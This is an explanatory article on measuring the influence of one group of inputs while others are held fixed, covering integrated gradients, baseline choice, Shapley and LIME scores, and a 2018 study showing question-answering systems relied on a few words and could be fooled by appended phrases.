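# Isolating the influence of one group of inputs on a model while the others are held fixed

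## What does it mean to isolate the influence of one group of inputs?

Many machine-learning models take more than one kind of input. A system that answers questions about tables receives a question and a table, a visual question-answering system receives a question and an image, and a language model may receive an instruction and a set of documents. Isolating the influence of one kind of input means changing only that input, keeping the others fixed, and measuring how much the model's output changes. Researchers do this mostly to find out what a correct answer depends on. For example, a system asked about Olympic medals may name the right country because it used the words in the question, or because the country in the first row of a medal table is usually a good guess, and its test score would be the same in both cases.

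In the table case, we can write the model as a function F(q, t), where q is the question and t is the table. The value of F is the probability the model assigns to the answer it chose when given the real question and table. We keep that answer fixed in every comparison below and measure how its probability changes.

When the question words are being studied, they are the target group, and the table is the context, meaning the inputs that keep their actual values while the target group changes. The roles are swapped when the table is being studied. The baseline is the reference input from which the change is measured. An attribution splits the change in output from the baseline to the actual input into scores, one per word or table cell.

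Talk of influence has no definite meaning without a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, base the need for one on how people ordinarily assign blame. Someone who blames an outcome on a cause compares that outcome, at least implicitly, with what happens when the cause is absent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, similarly argue that asking how far an input is responsible for an output only makes sense once one has specified what the input should have been instead.

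The baseline that represents missing input is usually a black image for an image classifier and a vector of zeros in place of each word for a text model. When a model takes both a question and a table, the baseline can empty both, or it can empty the question and keep the table. Attribution with the second kind of baseline, which leaves the context intact, is called fixed-context attribution. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study question words. Its baseline combined an empty question, made of the padding values that fill unused word slots, with the original image, table or passage. The stated reason for not blacking out the image was to measure the influence of just the question words for a given image.

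### The fixed-context effect

Before anyone divides credit among single words, there is one number for the whole group. With q₀ standing for the empty question, the fixed-context effect of the question is

F(q, t) − F(q₀, t).

Suppose that a model gives its chosen answer the following probabilities, where t₀ is a blank table. The figures are illustrative.

| | Blank table (t₀) | Actual table (t) |
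|---|---|---|
| Blank question (q₀) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Actual question (q) | 0.15 | 0.90 |

With the table present, the question raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.90, so its fixed-context effect is 0.50. With the table blank, the same question raises it from 0.10 to 0.15, so the effect is 0.05. The model is the same in both cases, but a question about gold medals has little effect when the model has no medals to look up.

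The 0.50 measures only what these words added, given this table. People often want to know how much of the answer is due to the question rather than the table, and the table's own effect shows why 0.50 doesn't measure that. With the question in place, the table raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.90, an effect of 0.75. The two effects sum to 1.25, but the whole rise from both blank to both present is only 0.80, so they can't be shares of that rise. Each effect includes the part of the rise that needs the question and the table together, and how to measure and divide that part is a separate problem.

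Statisticians call this dependence "interaction". *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) defines it as the extent to which one input's influence on the prediction depends on another input, and gives the example of a bicycle rental model whose sensitivity to wind speed might vary with the temperature. The paper also distinguishes interaction from correlation. Wind and temperature may be correlated in the weather records without interacting in the model, or interact without being correlated.

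The choice of baseline also affects the scores for single inputs. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Mudrakarta and colleagues used, sums the output's gradients along a straight line from baseline to input. Its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, the word scores add up to 0.50 when the baseline keeps the table intact, while the word and cell scores together add up to 0.80 when the baseline is all blank. With the table intact, every cell scores exactly zero because it is identical in the baseline and the input. Blanking the table lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.15, so these zeros don't mean that the table was unimportant.

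*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model that multiplies two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The input is (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each number. From the baseline (1, 0), where the first number keeps its actual value, it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The model and the prediction are the same in both calculations, and Sarpong and Commey treat both results as valid answers to different comparison questions.

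One can also compare the model's answers instead of their probabilities. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of vision-language models, compares the answer a model gives with both inputs to the answers it gives with each input alone, and credits whichever inputs reproduce the joint answer by themselves. If both do, either input was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. The result is easier to read than a table of probabilities, but it loses a good deal of information. In the example, suppose that a probability of 0.40 is enough to rank the chosen answer first when the question is blank, but 0.15 is not enough when the table is blank. The rule then credits only the table and ignores the 0.50 that the question added.

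### Two senses of "conditioning"

Researchers often say they measure the influence of the question "conditional on" the table, but this phrase has two meanings that lead to different numbers.

Holding the table fixed can mean leaving it at its actual value while the experimenter changes the question. Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* introduced a family of measures for how strongly a system's inputs influence its outputs. For example, suppose a hiring system receives an applicant's gender and their ability to lift heavy weights, and that these correlate with each other and with the decisions. To learn whether gender influenced the decision about an applicant, we can keep the lifting ability fixed, change the gender, and check whether the decision changes.

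In the other sense, one draws replacements for the removed inputs from values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. Instead of using an empty question, one averages F(Q, t) over the questions people would ask about this particular table, which gives E[F(Q, t) | T = t]. For a table of Olympic medals, most of those questions concern medals, and many may well lead to the same few countries. If the chosen answer had an average probability of 0.60 over such questions, the effect of the actual question would be 0.30 instead of 0.50. Both calculations hold the table fixed, but the first compares the actual question with an empty one, while the second compares it with the questions people typically ask about this table.

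*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the two approaches interventional and observational. The interventional approach breaks the statistical dependence between the kept and removed inputs, while the observational approach preserves it.

Preserving the dependence between inputs can give credit to an input the model never uses when the context can be missing too. This happens with the Shapley value, which is an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Janzing and colleagues construct a model with two binary inputs, here called the table and the question, that always agree and take each value half the time. The model returns the table and ignores the question. Suppose both equal 1. Before either input is known, the expected output is 1/2. Revealing the question first also determines the table, so the expected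 output rises to 1 and the question gets a credit of 1/2. Revealing the question after the table does not change the expected output, so the question gets no credit. The question's average credit over the two orders is 1/4, half of the total. If the missing input is instead drawn without regard to the known one, the question gets no credit in either order.

The question received spurious credit only in the order in which the table was still missing. With the table in place, it received none under either sense of conditioning, so this error does not affect the fixed-context effect of a whole group. It can still affect the scores of single words. If one removes a word and fills the gap with something plausible given its neighbours, a word that the model ignores can get credit for carrying information about a neighbour that the model uses.

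The problem also occurs in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the observational Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero scores, whereas replacement from a baseline gave them zero. They also found that the observational scores are fragile. When no value in the data occurs twice, exactly one record matches the case being explained on any input, and all inputs get equal scores. Table questions are close to this situation. WikiTableQuestions, which Mudrakarta and colleagues used in their table study, has 22,033 questions over 2,108 tables, or about ten per table, which is little data for estimating what people would plausibly ask.

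The interventional approach has its own drawback, since it makes the model process inputs that no user would ever supply, such as an empty question beside a full table. That drawback seems acceptable for finding out what influenced this model's output on this occasion, but because of it the replacement needs its own check.

### Influence on the model and usefulness for predicting the truth

F is the probability of the answer that the model chose, and that answer may be wrong. A fixed-context effect of 0.50 is the same size whether the question words pushed the model toward the right country or the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues separate the model's behavior from facts about the world by treating the inputs as causes of a technical system's output, without making claims about causes outside the computer.

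Which of the two matters depends on the goal, and Chen and colleagues tested one example of each. For the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults from LendingClub data, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and then set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This makes sense because an applicant who wants a different decision from the model has to change a feature it uses. For the second, they took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated cluster and drop the others, but a biologist looking for candidates wants to see the whole cluster. Chen and colleagues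 call the first use "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

The fixed-context effect is like the measure in the loan example. It captures how much the question influences one model, so it can't be used to judge how informative questions are in general.

A useful input can also have no measurable influence. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, study the reverse of the question-word case, with documents as the target group and the user's prompt held fixed. In their example, a passage correctly states that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage hardly changes the response, so the passage scores near zero although it supports the answer. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it is redundant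 for this model. For four attribution methods, agreement between the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale that runs to 1.

### What the calculation assumes

Reading 0.50 as the influence of the question assumes that the two groups can vary separately, so that emptying the question leaves the table unchanged and removes everything that came from the question. Some systems violate this assumption by design. For example, the table system in the 2018 study received extra inputs that marked matches between question words and table contents, and these inputs depend on both groups.

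One also has to assume that the replacement is meaningful. The 0.40 in the example should be the model's output in the absence of a question, but a network that never met an empty question in training might produce 0.40 only because the input is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that one can interpret the scores without reference to the baseline. The output is often not close to zero when the baseline keeps a whole table or image. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that their visual system kept about 44% of its original accuracy on empty questions. Reports of the 0.50 should therefore include the 0.40.

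The remaining assumption is that readers will take the 0.50 to apply only to this table. As Butler and colleagues point out, when two inputs interact, one cannot state the influence of either without fixing the other or averaging over it. Fixed-context attribution fixes the other input at a single value. With another table, the same question might add 0.70 to the probability of the answer, or lower it. With the blank table in the example, it added 0.05.

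## How is each word scored while the table stays fixed?

Integrated gradients divides the question's fixed-context effect, 0.50 in the running example, among the question's words using the model's gradients. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Neural-network software can compute the gradients for all inputs at once.

The gradient at the actual input can be zero even when that input mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would fall to 0 if the input did. The same can happen with question words once a model is nearly certain of its answer. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from baseline to input. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient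 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

### The calculation

Let x stand for all the numbers that make up the actual input, and x′ for the corresponding numbers in the baseline. The score of the i-th number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance between the baseline value and the actual value.

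A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. With the table held fixed, the calculation for a question therefore goes as follows.

1. Look up the embedding of every question word.
2. Build the baseline from the padding embedding in every word position and an unchanged copy of the table.
3. Choose a number of steps m. For each k from 1 to m, move every word embedding the fraction k/m of the way from padding to its actual value, and run the model on the result together with the actual table.
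4. At each step, compute the gradient of the chosen answer's probability for every number in every embedding, and average these gradients over the m steps.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the actual number and the padding number.
6. Add up the products within each embedding, which gives one score per word.

The table needs no special treatment after the second step. Its cells score zero, whatever their gradients, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for each of them. The table still affects the word scores because it is part of the input at every step and the gradients for the words depend on it.

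Completeness holds because the scores add up the changes in output along the line. When α increases slightly, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times its movement. Adding these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole difference in output between the two ends. Only the words move, so their scores add up to F(q, t) − F(q₀, t), the fixed-context effect of the question.

The sum over m steps only approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system whose output was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output and to increase m if the two differ. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, 20 steps give each input a score of 0.525 instead of 0.5, so the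 scores add up to 1.05 instead of 1. With 100 steps, they add up to 1.01.

Unlike a probability, a single input's score can be negative or greater than 1. Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the method to Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", they scored each input's contribution to the choice of an operation that picks the first row. The word "gold" scored 0.98, "most" scored −0.62 and "nation" scored −0.42, while an extra input that marks matches between the question and the column names scored 1.96. Because the negative scores offset the positive ones, all the scores for this choice add up to 0.99, which is about the largest change a probability can undergo.

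### Fixing the table can reverse the order of two words

It may seem simpler to run integrated gradients once with an all-blank baseline and then ignore the scores of the table cells. This gives different word scores, and the difference can be more than one of scale. Consider the model

f = 0.6a + bt

where a and b are question words, t is the table, and each is 1 when present and 0 when blank. The output here is a raw score, not a probability. Word a has an effect of its own, as a word might if it pushed the model toward a popular answer whatever the table contained. Word b works only through the table, like the word "gold" when it points to a column.

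With the table fixed, t equals 1 at every step along the line, so the gradient stays at 0.6 for a and 1 for b, and these are their scores. With an all-blank baseline, t rises from 0 to 1 together with the words. The gradient for b equals t and the gradient for t equals b, so both average 0.5.

| Input | Score with the table fixed | Score with an all-blank baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Word a | 0.6 | 0.6 |
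| Word b | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Table t | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Word b ranks first with the table fixed, but word a ranks first with the all-blank baseline. Both columns divide the same total of 1.6, because the model returns 0 for an empty question whether or not the table is there. The order changes because the all-blank baseline gives the table half the credit for the joint effect of b and t. Word a has no joint effect with the table, so its score doesn't change. No rescaling of the word scores can undo this, because the fraction each word loses depends on how much it relies on the table.

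The fixed-table order is the right one for finding out which word matters more given this table. Removing b lowers the output by 1.0, and removing a lowers it by 0.6. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a similar choice of baseline for a rejected loan applicant. If the baseline has the applicant's actual age, the attribution goes only to things the applicant can change, such as getting a high-school diploma. They add that this freedom to choose the baseline has a drawback, because the reader has to keep the baseline in mind to interpret the scores.

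### Other ways to score the same words

**Single-word deletion** removes one word at a time and keeps the other words and the table fixed. The score of word i is the drop in output, F(q, t) minus the output for the question without word i. A ten-word question takes eleven runs of the model. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on a model that outsiders can only query. All of these methods require choosing a replacement for a removed word, such as padding or a neutral word.

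**Baseline Shapley**, which Sundararajan and Najmi propose, applies the Shapley value with a baseline in place of missing inputs. To restrict it to the question, let N be the set of its n words, and let v(S) be the output when the words in S have their actual values, the other words are padding, and the table is intact. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

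where the sum runs over all sets S of words that leave out word i. This is the word's average contribution over all orders, starting from the empty question. In any single order the words' contributions add up to F(q, t) − F(q₀, t), so the averages do too. Including the table cells as further inputs would not alter the word scores, provided the baseline contains the same table, because adding a cell would never change anything.

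Calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words, which means 1,024 runs for ten words and over a million for twenty. Researchers can instead sample random orders of the words, which takes about one run per word in each order.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores words by fitting a **local linear model**. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the text version. LIME draws a random number of words to delete, picks that many words at random, deletes every occurrence of them and records the model's output. After repeating this 5,000 times by default, it fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which words were present. Versions with fewer deletions get more weight in the fit, and the regression coefficients are the word scores. Deleting only question words keeps the table fixed.

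The weights depend on a setting called the bandwidth, which controls how quickly a version loses weight as more words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and the choice can change the sign of a score. In one of their documents, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2; the default is 0.25. They do prove that the method gives sensible scores for linear models and simple decision trees. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found that for linear functions the coefficients are proportional to the gradient, but that poorly chosen parameters can make the method miss important inputs.

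In the earlier example, fixing t at 1 reduces the model to 0.6a + b. The two words no longer affect each other, so all four methods score them 0.6 and 1.0. The methods disagree when the question words interact. The table below compares them on a ten-word question in which two words together raise the probability by 0.50 and neither has any effect without the other.

| Method | Runs of the model | Do the scores add up to the question's effect? | Score of each of the two words |
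|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, with gradients | Yes, apart from approximation error | 0.25 if the model multiplies them |
| Single-word deletion | 11 | Not in general | 0.50 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1,024 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Local linear model | 5,000 by default | Not in general | About 0.33 with the default bandwidth |

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain most of these differences. They show that fourteen methods all compute weighted sums of the effects inputs have individually and the effects sets of inputs have only jointly. Single-word deletion gives the whole joint effect to every word involved, so it counts the 0.50 twice. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, while integrated gradients divides it according to the power to which each input appears in the model's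 formula.

Suppose two models compute ab and a²b, where a and b are each 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. The models return the same output for any text, so deletion and Baseline Shapley each give a word the same score in both models. Integrated gradients gives the two words 1/2 each for ab, but 2/3 and 1/3 for a²b. The difference comes entirely from inputs with partly present words, which no user can type. For images, though, the intermediate inputs are darker versions of the original, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Baseline Shapley is likely to construct less realistic inputs, with black pixels scattered among actual pixels.

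### Is an even split right?

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) treats it as intuitive that two inputs that help only when both are active should share the credit equally. Deng and colleagues likewise hold that an attribution should distribute each joint effect exactly once, a requirement that single-word deletion does not meet.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) argues that splitting an interaction's effect evenly between inputs can hide how sensitive the model is to each one. In the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, when each input equals 1 and has an average of 0, the Shapley value gives every input a score of 1, even though changing X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of changing X₁. Single-word deletion would reflect this difference, with scores of 1, 2 and 2.

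Both sides have a point, because they use scores for different purposes. Deletion is suited to finding the word whose removal would do the most damage, while dividing a total into shares requires a method with completeness. No single set of scores can do both when words interact. Suppose two words matter only together and their joint effect is 1. Removing either word eliminates the whole effect, so deletion gives each word a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 instead of 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies a related limit in models that build each prediction from one contribution per input. When the inputs are correlated, such models cannot match the effects of inserting and deleting whole subsets, and the minimum error the paper calculated grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

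Deletion can also understate a word's effect when words are redundant. If either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a model call a review negative, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value gives each word half of the effect. A model may therefore have used a word that has a deletion score of zero, or a question whose words all score zero.

### Scores for a phrase or a whole question

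One can score a group of words by adding up the scores of its words or by removing the whole group and measuring the change. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) notes that integrated gradients and the Shapley value allow scores to be added, but that one can also score groups directly and then study the individual inputs.

With the table fixed, completeness guarantees that the question's word scores add up to the model's output with the question minus its output without it, under both integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls the sum of the scores in a group a natural group score when the groups don't overlap and together cover all inputs, because the group scores then also add up to the total change.

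With an all-blank baseline, the word scores don't add up to the effect of removing the question. In the model 0.6a + bt, they add up to 1.1, but emptying the question while keeping the actual table lowers the output by 1.6. The remaining 0.5 is credited to the table. A researcher who reports 1.1 as the effect of removing the question therefore understates it by almost a third.

A phrase within the question can cause the same trouble even when the table is fixed. Suppose the output is 1 if "most", "gold" and "medals" are all present and 0 otherwise. Baseline Shapley gives each word 1/3, so the scores for "gold" and "medals" add up to 2/3, but removing the phrase lowers the output by 1. If we treat "gold medals" as a single input and recalculate, the phrase and "most" each get 1/2. The sum is higher only because it counts the phrase as two inputs.

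Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compared the summed scores with the Shapley value of the group as a unit. They proved that the two are equal if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they fill in missing inputs with values that are plausible given the known ones. With a fixed baseline, the additive form is enough. They prefer to score groups as units, partly because it takes much less computation. Putting 50 inputs into five groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³.

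A phrase should have its own score if the model treats it as a unit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, measure this as the share of the words' total effects, ignoring signs, that comes from combinations containing the whole phrase. In BERT-large, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the share was 0.743 for "mesmerizing performances" but 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which includes only half of the film title "Blair Witch". A low share means that the words often act separately or with words outside the phrase, so a single score for the phrase can be misleading.

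One could also put all inputs that interact in the same group. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) proves for its own method that the group scores then add up to the full change in output, and *Shapley Sets* similarly puts X₂ and X₃ in one group and gives them a joint score. For table questions, however, this would often group a word such as "gold" with the column it refers to, so the score would no longer separate the question's influence from the table's.

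## What did the method reveal about question-answering systems in 2018?

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied fixed-context attribution to three question-answering systems, one each for tables, images and passages of text. All three gave many correct answers that depended on only a few of the question's words, often not the ones a person would consider important. The systems are long out of date; the table system answered 33.5% of validation questions correctly, while a system in *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA* (2026) reaches about 79% on the same dataset. The study is still a useful example because the researchers also changed the questions, tables and passages and ran the systems again to check whether the word scores had identified the right words.

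### The table system and its data

The table questions came from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015). Pasupat and Liang randomly selected Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns. They paid crowd workers to write questions about each table, had other workers answer them, and kept only answers that at least two workers agreed on. A typical question is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" The test tables don't appear in the training data, so a system has to handle column names that weren't in its training data.

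The system itself was Neural Programmer, a neural network that writes a short program and runs it on the table. Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Programmer*, introduced the design and tested it on artificial tables. Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, adapted it to WikiTableQuestions. Each program has four steps, and at each step the network chooses one of 15 operations and one column. The steps pass along a set of selected rows, which at the start contains the whole table. The operations that matter most here are:

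- "reset", which selects every row again and also serves as a way of doing nothing
- "max", which keeps the row with the largest value in the chosen column
- "first", which keeps the topmost selected row
- "previous", which replaces each selected row with the row above it
- "print", which returns what the selected rows contain in the chosen column

For "which section is longest?", the network used "reset" twice, then "max" on the column of kilometres and "print" on the column of names.

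Neural Programmer learned from questions, tables and answers, without seeing correct programs, so during training a program that returned the right answer counted as a success even if it didn't represent what the question meant. Such programs, which Pasupat and Liang (2016) call "spurious" in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, are easy to find. Using their own program language, they searched for every program up to a certain size that returned the right answer and found about 25,000 per question on average.

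A four-step program involves eight choices, an operation and a column at each step, and Mudrakarta and colleagues scored the question words separately for each choice. F is therefore the probability of one operation or column rather than of the answer. The baseline kept the table intact and set the extra inputs that mark column matches to zero.

### A correct answer from the first row

For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", Neural Programmer chose the operations "reset", "previous", "first" and "print". "Reset" selects every row. "Previous" moves the selection up by one, which drops the last row. "First" keeps the top row, and "print" returns the nation in it. The program never compares medal counts, so its answer was right only because the table happened to list the nations in order of gold medals.

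The network chose the gold column in the third step, but "first" doesn't use a column, so this choice had no effect. Someone who looked only at the answer and the chosen columns would have seen nothing wrong.

With the baseline input, an empty question and the same table, the network chose "reset", "previous", "max" on the column of total medals, and "print" on the column of nations. This program finds the nation with the most medals overall. To make it correct, the question only had to change the column from "total" to "gold". The question did that, but it also replaced "max" with "first". The word scores given earlier for this question, positive for "gold" and negative for "most", measure each word's contribution to that replacement. The negative score makes sense because "most" is one of the words that usually lead the network to choose "max".

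Mudrakarta and colleagues tested how often the system depended on such accidents by running it, without retraining, on altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had devised to detect spurious programs. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, a loss equal to almost a third of the correct answers.

The altered tables differ from the originals in more than row order, although Mudrakarta and colleagues present this as a test of reliance on that order. Pasupat and Liang filled each column with values drawn from the same column of the original table, so entries that had shared a row usually no longer did. They also kept sorted columns sorted, so if the gold column ran from highest to lowest in the original table, the first row of the altered table still contains the winner. The gold-medals program would therefore pass this test.

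The altered tables also expose accidents that don't involve row order. In one of Pasupat and Liang's examples, the question asks where an athlete last finished in first place, and a spurious program gets the right answer by picking the row with the longest time. Some of the drop may also come from errors in the reference answers. Crowd workers supplied these for the altered tables, and in 9% of the examples that Pasupat and Liang checked, the workers' answers ruled out the correct program. So the 23% is good evidence that many correct answers depended on accidents of the table, but it doesn't measure how many depended on row order.

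*It was the training data pruning too!* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) provides separate evidence that spurious programs in the training data do harm. It studied a later table system that learned from lists of candidate programs. The system's accuracy was 43.3% when the spurious candidates were filtered out and 36.3% when they were left in. The paper's example of a spurious candidate is a program that answers the gold-medals question by selecting the country in the first row.

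### Programs chosen with an empty question

When the question is empty, the program depends only on the table, and Mudrakarta and colleagues call it a table-specific default program. They list 20 default sequences of operations for 320 tables, and the two most common account for 177 of the tables.

They then reversed the roles of the two groups, making the column names the target group, and used integrated gradients to score how much each name contributed to the choices in the default program. The table below lists the five most common sequences, with some of the column names that most often influenced them. "Most frequent entry" is an operation that keeps the rows containing a column's most common value.

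| Default operations | Number of tables | Influential column names | Likely kind of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, max, print | 109 | date, position, points, competition | Sports results |
| reset, previous, max, print | 68 | rank, total, bronze, gold, silver, nation | Medal tallies |
| reset, reset, first, print | 29 | name, year, nationality, rank | Player rankings |
| reset, most frequent entry, first, print | 25 | title, role, genre, score | Awards |
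| reset, reset, min, print | 17 | year, height, floors, name | Buildings |

A plausible explanation for the medal-tally sequence is that many medal tables end with a row of totals, which contains the largest number in every medal column. A program that finds the maximum has to exclude that row, and "previous" does so. But some medal tables have no totals row. In those, "previous" removes a real country, so a question about the country with the fewest medals could get the wrong answer.

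The network can't distinguish the two kinds of table because its choice of operation depends on column names, not cell contents. In the original design by Neelakantan and colleagues, the choice depends on the question and a record of the operations and columns chosen so far. This record is blank at the first step, so with an empty question the first operation must be the same for every table, and all 20 sequences do start with "reset". Column names enter the record once the network has chosen a column, so they can influence operations from the second step onwards.

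This reversal scored the column names with an empty question, whereas the question-word analysis scored the words with the actual table. In the running example, the table's effect is 0.30 when the question is blank and 0.75 with the actual question. A column name could therefore matter little for the default program but a great deal for a particular question.

On average, 36.9% of the operations that Neural Programmer selected for actual questions matched the default program for the same table. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies significantly on the table. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches to expect by chance. Nearly all default programs end with "print", and Neelakantan and colleagues report that Neural Programmer used "print" for 69.3% of the questions it answered correctly, so many operations would match even if the question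 alone had determined them. Comparing the selected operations with the default programs of other, randomly chosen tables would have shown how much of the 36.9% was due to the specific table.

### How few words were enough

A system that understands questions should do badly when most of the words are missing. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this by ranking words by how often each was the highest-scoring word in a question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from the questions and measured accuracy as they restored more words. If only "how" and "many" are allowed, for example, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" becomes "How many".

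Neural Programmer still answered about 17% of all questions correctly, more than half its original accuracy, when all but five vocabulary items were deleted from the questions. The five were "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker that the system adds when a phrase in the question matches an entry in the table. The inputs that mark column matches were also kept, so the network could still receive some information about the deleted words.

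Many of the questions the system could answer asked for a count, which makes the result less strange than it sounds. In the evaluation by Neelakantan and colleagues, 30.7% of the correct answers came from programs that end by counting rows, and "many", "number" and "total" all lead the network to count.

The image system, from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017), uses the question to weight parts of the image and picks one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Its accuracy was 61.1% on the validation set of VQA 1.0, a collection of 614,163 questions about photographs.

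When every word except "color" was removed from the questions, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most of that accuracy did not come from the word, since the system kept 44.3% of its original accuracy even with empty questions. Questions that don't contain "color" become empty in this test, so keeping the word can only help with questions that contain it.

Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from the 44.3% accuracy that the system relies largely on the image. They may be right, but a system that ignored both inputs and always gave the most common answer would also be correct some of the time. Showing that the image mattered would require changing it too.

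The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses generic words like these to identify the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then chooses among the few answers of that type that it can give for the image. This would explain how it answered so many questions while giving low scores to the nouns.

### Do the high-scoring words control the answer?

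If the scores are right, adding high-scoring words to a question should often change the answer, even in a phrase that adds nothing to the meaning. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote phrases such as "in not a lot of words" and attached them to the questions. In Neural Programmer, "not" often triggered the operations "next", "last" and "min". The researchers also wrote control phrases from low-scoring words, such as "please answer" and "tell me".

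| System and phrases | Original accuracy | Accuracy with a single phrase | Accuracy across all phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, high-scoring words | 33.5% | 10.0% to 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Tables, low-scoring words | 33.5% | 29.5% to 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Images, high-scoring words | 61.1% | 31.7% to 35.5% | 19% |
| Images, low-scoring words | 61.1% | 49.8% to 55.7% | 46.9% |

The last column gives the study's best-known results. Mudrakarta and colleagues describe these figures as the union of separate attacks, which means that a question counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase. For tables, they tried each of the four high-scoring phrases at the beginning and at the end of the question. Accuracy by this combined measure was 3.3%, while the most damaging single phrase, "in not a lot of words" at the end of the question, left it at 10.0%.

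Counting the worst result over several attempts makes people and systems alike look less reliable. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to passages. Human accuracy fell by 13.1 points when they counted the worst result from up to five variants, but by only 3.4 points in a version of the test without that rule.

The comparison between high-scoring and low-scoring phrases is more informative than the 3.3%. For images, accuracy was 19% with the three high-scoring phrases and 46.9% with the three low-scoring ones. The worst-case rule applied equally to both sets because they were the same size. Phrase length doesn't explain the gap either. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first reduced accuracy to 32.5% and the second to 49.8%.

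Small changes within a question could have the same effect. In a conference talk on the study, Mudrakarta and colleagues showed that Neural Programmer answered "Which country won the most medals?" with Cuba, by finding the maximum in the column of totals. Changing "the most medals" to "the most number of medals" made it use the bronze column instead and answer Argentina.

In a gentler test, the researchers deleted words they considered free of content, such as "the", "is" and "of", from the questions that Neural Programmer had originally answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%. It could only fall or stay the same, because they did not try the deletion on questions the system had got wrong. The image system's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 52.0% in a similar test.

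This change is also more realistic than an odd phrase at the start of a question, since people often leave out such words when they type a search. Mudrakarta and colleagues give the example of a user typing "top ethnicity" instead of "what ethnicity is at the top?" In the full question, the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and removing it led to a wrong answer.

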